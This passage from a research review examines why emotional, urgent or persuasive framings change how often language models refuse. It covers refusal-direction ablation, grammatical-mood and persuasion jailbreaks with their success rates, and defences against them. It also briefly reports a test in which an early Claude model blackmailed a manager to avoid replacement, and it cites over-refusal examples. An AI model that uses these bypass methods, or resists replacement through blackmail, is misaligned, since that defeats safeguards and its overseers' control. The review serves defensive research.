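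- **Changed wording:** a plea alters the grammar of the request, and models refuse some grammatical forms less often than others.
- **Apparent legitimacy:** the framing supplies a reason that makes the request look acceptable.
- **Suspicion:** scammers often rush their victims, so urgency makes the request look worse.

More than one of these explanations may be right, since different framings may work in different ways. The explanations also imply different things about what happens inside a model, and researchers can measure some of that in open-weight models.

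### One direction for refusal

While a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as thousands of numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in that space in 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted one average from the other:

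r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They did this at many points in the model and kept the single vector r that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. To remove that direction from an activation x, they calculated

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1. In two dimensions, removing the horizontal direction from the point (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

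Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A single direction doesn't fully explain refusals, even in these models from 2024 and earlier. After permanently removing it from Llama 2 7B, Arditi and colleagues got harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. In some models, then, text placed before a request can still strongly affect refusals after the direction is removed.

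### Recognising harm without refusing

A model usually both recognises harmful instructions as harmful and refuses them, so subtracting its average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones can't separate recognition from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by including harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's message, the activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the fixed markers that come before the reply, they clustered mainly by whether the model refused.

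A second experiment tested whether the two signals have different effects. The researchers followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model would normally answer with "No". Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes". Pushing them in the refusal direction generally left the answer unchanged, although the same kind of push could make the model refuse a harmless request without the added question.

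This lets us compare the explanations. If a plea only strengthens the model's tendency to help, or only changes the grammar, the refusal signal should weaken while the harm signal stays the same. If the plea makes the request look legitimate, the harm signal should weaken too. If it makes the request look suspicious, both signals should strengthen.

Zhao and colleagues measured the harm signal in prompts that each model had failed to refuse. The table shows how many of those prompts the signal still marked as harmful.

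| Model | Optimised nonsense suffixes | Elaborate templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

The persuasive prompts, which used the techniques of Zeng and colleagues, worked in both ways. Many got an answer even though the model still registered them as harmful. Between 25% and 58% of the persuasive prompts, depending on the model, registered as harmless, a much larger share than for the nonsense suffixes.

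Persuasive rewrites sometimes ask for less than the original request did, so a lower harm signal may be accurate rather than a sign that persuasion deceived the model. The prompts also covered many kinds of persuasion, with no separate result for urgency or danger. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harm and refusal directions also separate in certain layers of models from five families, and hypothesises that some successful attacks exploit this separation.

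### When a plea stops being a command

*Mood Matters* measured how much compliance depends on a request's grammatical form, such as a command ("Tell me how to mend a puncture") or a statement ("I'm desperate to know how to mend a puncture"). It tested 16 models from eight families on 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms, and counted a request as answered if any of ten tries succeeded. The conditional form was the most successful in every model, raising the share of requests answered by 15 (Tulu 3 70B) to 71 (Apertus 8B) percentage points compared with commands. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the gap grew with size.

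Commands also got ten tries, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. In a check of 120 responses, most of the judge's errors were harmful answers it missed, so the true rates may be higher.

A simpler explanation would be that the rewriting made the requests milder. To check, the researchers trained a classifier on the activations produced by harmful and harmless commands, then applied it to the other forms. It was about 70% accurate on every form, so the rewriting seems to have preserved the harmful content. But guessing would be right half the time, and a classifier this weak could miss a moderate softening.

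Direct intervention in Gemma 2 2B provides stronger evidence. The researchers found an internal feature that responds to imperative verbs and amplified it while the model read harmful requests that weren't phrased as commands. The model then refused every request it had previously answered, compared with only 18% when randomly chosen features were amplified. Suppressing the imperative feature had a weaker effect on harmful commands. The model answered 23 of the 100, and only 8 of those answers were harmful. Grammar evidently affects whether this model refuses, but harmful content can sustain a refusal without the imperative feature.

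The likely source is the training data. In the public datasets behind three open models, between 59% and 87% of user prompts ended in a command rather than a question, so the models learned to refuse mainly from examples phrased as commands.

This evidence doesn't show that pleas work through grammar. *Mood Matters* didn't test pleas, and many pleas are plain statements of need, which Gemma refused almost as often as commands (98 versus 100 times out of 100). The grammatical explanation best fits rewritten requests, such as the fearful versions in Panda and Rai's experiment, which can turn a command into a worried question. It can't account for the effects of disaster stories or short prefixes, because those leave the wording of the request unchanged.

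### The pull towards helping

Panda and Rai suggest a version of the competing-objectives explanation, in which models learn from ordinary text to cooperate when they meet politeness, curiosity or vulnerability, while safety training concentrates on harmful requests in neutral wording. They didn't test this account, and their own results fit it poorly. Desperate wording, the most direct appeal for help among their eleven tones, got fewer answers than the original requests. Disaster stories are also a problem for the account, because they raised compliance without containing any appeal.

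A model that becomes more inclined to help may still withhold the restricted answer, since it can help a frightened person in other ways. In *EmoRSS*, Llama and Qwen sometimes responded to a distressed user with sympathy without completing the task, even when it was harmless.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a user is upset or in danger. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters feeling a given emotion, for 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which gave them a vector for "afraid", another for "desperate" and so on. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

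One experiment varied the danger in a message while keeping its tone cheerful. The user says that a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, with the largest difference just before the reply. The increase therefore reflected the danger rather than the user's mood. Anthropic reports that in a similar test with rising doses, "afraid" increased while "calm" fell.

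Danger to the user can favour either compliance or refusal, depending on the situation. In this example, it is a reason to withhold what the user wants, but in another of the researchers' scenarios, where someone is hiding from an intruder, it is a reason to answer quickly.

Eight further prompts give some support to the idea that the model is pulled towards helping. Whatever the user's mood, the "loving" vector was more active just before the reply than at the end of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues read this as preparation for a caring response, but such a response could just as well be a gentle refusal. In one transcript, the "anger" vector was active while the model considered a request to get young, low-income gamblers to spend more, which it then refused.

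The vectors can also change behaviour. In a simulated company, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the manager in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the rate substantially, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it. This suggests how a frightening story could make a model less restrained without any request for help, much as raising arousal reduced refusals in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. But blackmail by an agent is very different from answering a restricted question. Strengthening and weakening the same vectors while the model answers AdvBench requests would test the effect on refusals much more directly.

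### Reasons and suspicion

Legitimacy explains more of the behavioural results than does a general wish to help. In the MedGemma study, the exam and doctor framings raised compliance far more than an order to answer, which gave no reason. The persuasive prompts that registered as harmless in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also fit this explanation, because a convincing reason should change how harmful the request looks. This evidence is weaker because framings that give reasons often change other things too, such as the content of the request.

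This explanation implies that an emergency story should work better when the requested information could plausibly help in the emergency. If the model were responding only to the pleading, the relevance of the request would make little difference.

Of the four explanations, only suspicion directly predicts a fall in compliance. Text about scams is common enough that a model could well associate pressure to act quickly with bad intentions. The fall under the urgency prefix fits this explanation, except in gpt-oss, where advice to slow down lowered compliance nearly as much.

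A framing can also backfire when the model does not classify the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that when Llama 2 refused a harmless request, its harm signal usually still marked the request as harmless. They take this as evidence that superficial features of the wording can trigger a refusal. Words such as "anxiety" might likewise have caused the extra refusals of distressed users in *EmoRSS*, even if the model's harm signal marked the task as harmless. Measuring that signal with and without an urgency prefix would show, at least in open-weight models, whether the prefix makes the request register as harmful or triggers refusals through its wording alone.

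### Stripping the appeal from the message

If the framing causes the problem, a developer can have a second model remove it before the main model sees the message. Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite emotional requests in a neutral style with the same meaning. Llama 3.3 70B's compliance with HarmBench requests fell from 63.0% to 14.0%, close to the 10.5% for the original requests without emotional framing. Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 64.5% to 21.0%, still three times its original rate of 7.0%. Eleven of the sixteen models still answered more of the neutralised requests than of the originals.

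Part of the drop from 63.0% to 14.0% may come from how tries were counted, since the first figure probably reflects eleven tries per request and the second may reflect only one. GPT-4.1 also wrote the emotional versions, removed the emotion and judged the responses, so its biases could affect all three steps. Panda and Rai regard the drop as evidence that style causes the compliance, but a neutral rewrite may also change the grammar back to a command. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

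In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tried similar defences against their persuasive prompts. The models are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show the trade-off clearly. The last column gives GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model answers ordinary questions.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
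| Rephrase the message | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Tell the model to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summarise the core request | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summarise with a specially trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

GPT-4 still answered most of the requests after they were rephrased, probably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the persuasive argument. Summarising removes the argument and leaves the bare request, which the model can already refuse. The specially trained summariser worked best, but its training data included persuasive prompts paired with the plain requests behind them, so it might work less well on unfamiliar appeals.

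The percentages come from only 50 requests, so 2% is one request. If the defences were tested only on prompts that had already succeeded once, some of those prompts would have failed on a second try without any defence.

### What a rewrite can erase

Rewriting a prompt can also remove the evidence of a real emergency. Suppose a father writes in a panic that his daughter has swallowed a handful of tablets and is hard to wake, and asks how much of the drug is dangerous. A style neutraliser should remove the panic and keep the facts, but a summariser that extracts the core request might pass on only the question about dangerous doses. The main model would then receive a question that people planning to harm themselves or others also ask, and might refuse it without telling him to call an ambulance.

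The drop in MT-Bench scores shows that summarising damages ordinary conversations, but a general test can't measure how often summarising removes the mention of a medical emergency. To measure that, researchers would need to put real or realistic emergencies through the rewriting step and check whether the reply still contained the urgent advice.

A system could reduce the risk by using both versions of the message. It could decide from the stripped version whether to release restricted content, and write its reply from the original. The father would still get urgent advice even if the system withheld the dose. The system would also disregard every reason, including true ones, when deciding whether to release restricted content.

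### Defences that leave the message intact

Instructing a model to resist persuasion leaves the message intact. In the table above, this worked better than rephrasing on all three models and barely lowered GPT-4's general score. However, it helped GPT-4 much less than it helped GPT-3.5. Because the instruction treats appeals as something to resist, it could also make a model dismissive of people in real trouble. Zeng and colleagues didn't report how it affected honest users with an emergency.

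Another option is to monitor the model's own harm signal, which Zhao and colleagues used to flag requests that should have been refused, without changing the text. This caught 42% to 75% of the successful persuasive prompts, compared with 0% to 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. It also wrongly flagged up to about a fifth of the harmless requests that the models had refused. It missed the prompts that registered as harmless, so it offers the least protection when a framing has made the request look legitimate.

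Training can address the dependence on grammar directly. *Mood Matters* trained two copies of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of the Tulu 3 data. Safety examples made up about 1% of the training data. For one copy these examples were all commands, and for the other they varied in grammatical form. The table shows how many harmful requests got an answer in at least one of ten tries.

| Form of the harmful request | Trained on commands only | Trained on varied forms |
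|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 85% | 8% |
| Question about the past | 58% | 10% |
| Question in the passive voice | 49% | 13% |

Varied examples nearly closed the gap for conditionals, and scores on four general tests changed little. But the model became worse at refusing plain commands, possibly because it had fewer examples of refusing them. The researchers present this as a test of the cause, not a finished remedy.

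A similar remedy for emergency framings would be harder to build. If every training example with a frightened user ended in a refusal, the model would probably learn to refuse frightened users. The examples would have to include emergencies in which the model should answer, and others in which it should withhold part of the answer but still give first aid advice.

### Written rules and actual behaviour

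Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority when its other guidance conflicts. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec.

Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role in training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but that claim about training doesn't show how often Claude follows a given passage when a user claims that someone is dying. Other models have departed from written rules, as MedGemma did with Google's guidance and many agents did in *PropensityBench*.

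Showing that a rule about emergencies works would require a comparison. A developer could train two versions of a model, one with the rule and one without, and give both the same real and invented emergencies. If the rule worked as intended, the version with the rule would withhold more of the dangerous content from people with invented emergencies and give at least as much useful advice to people with real ones.
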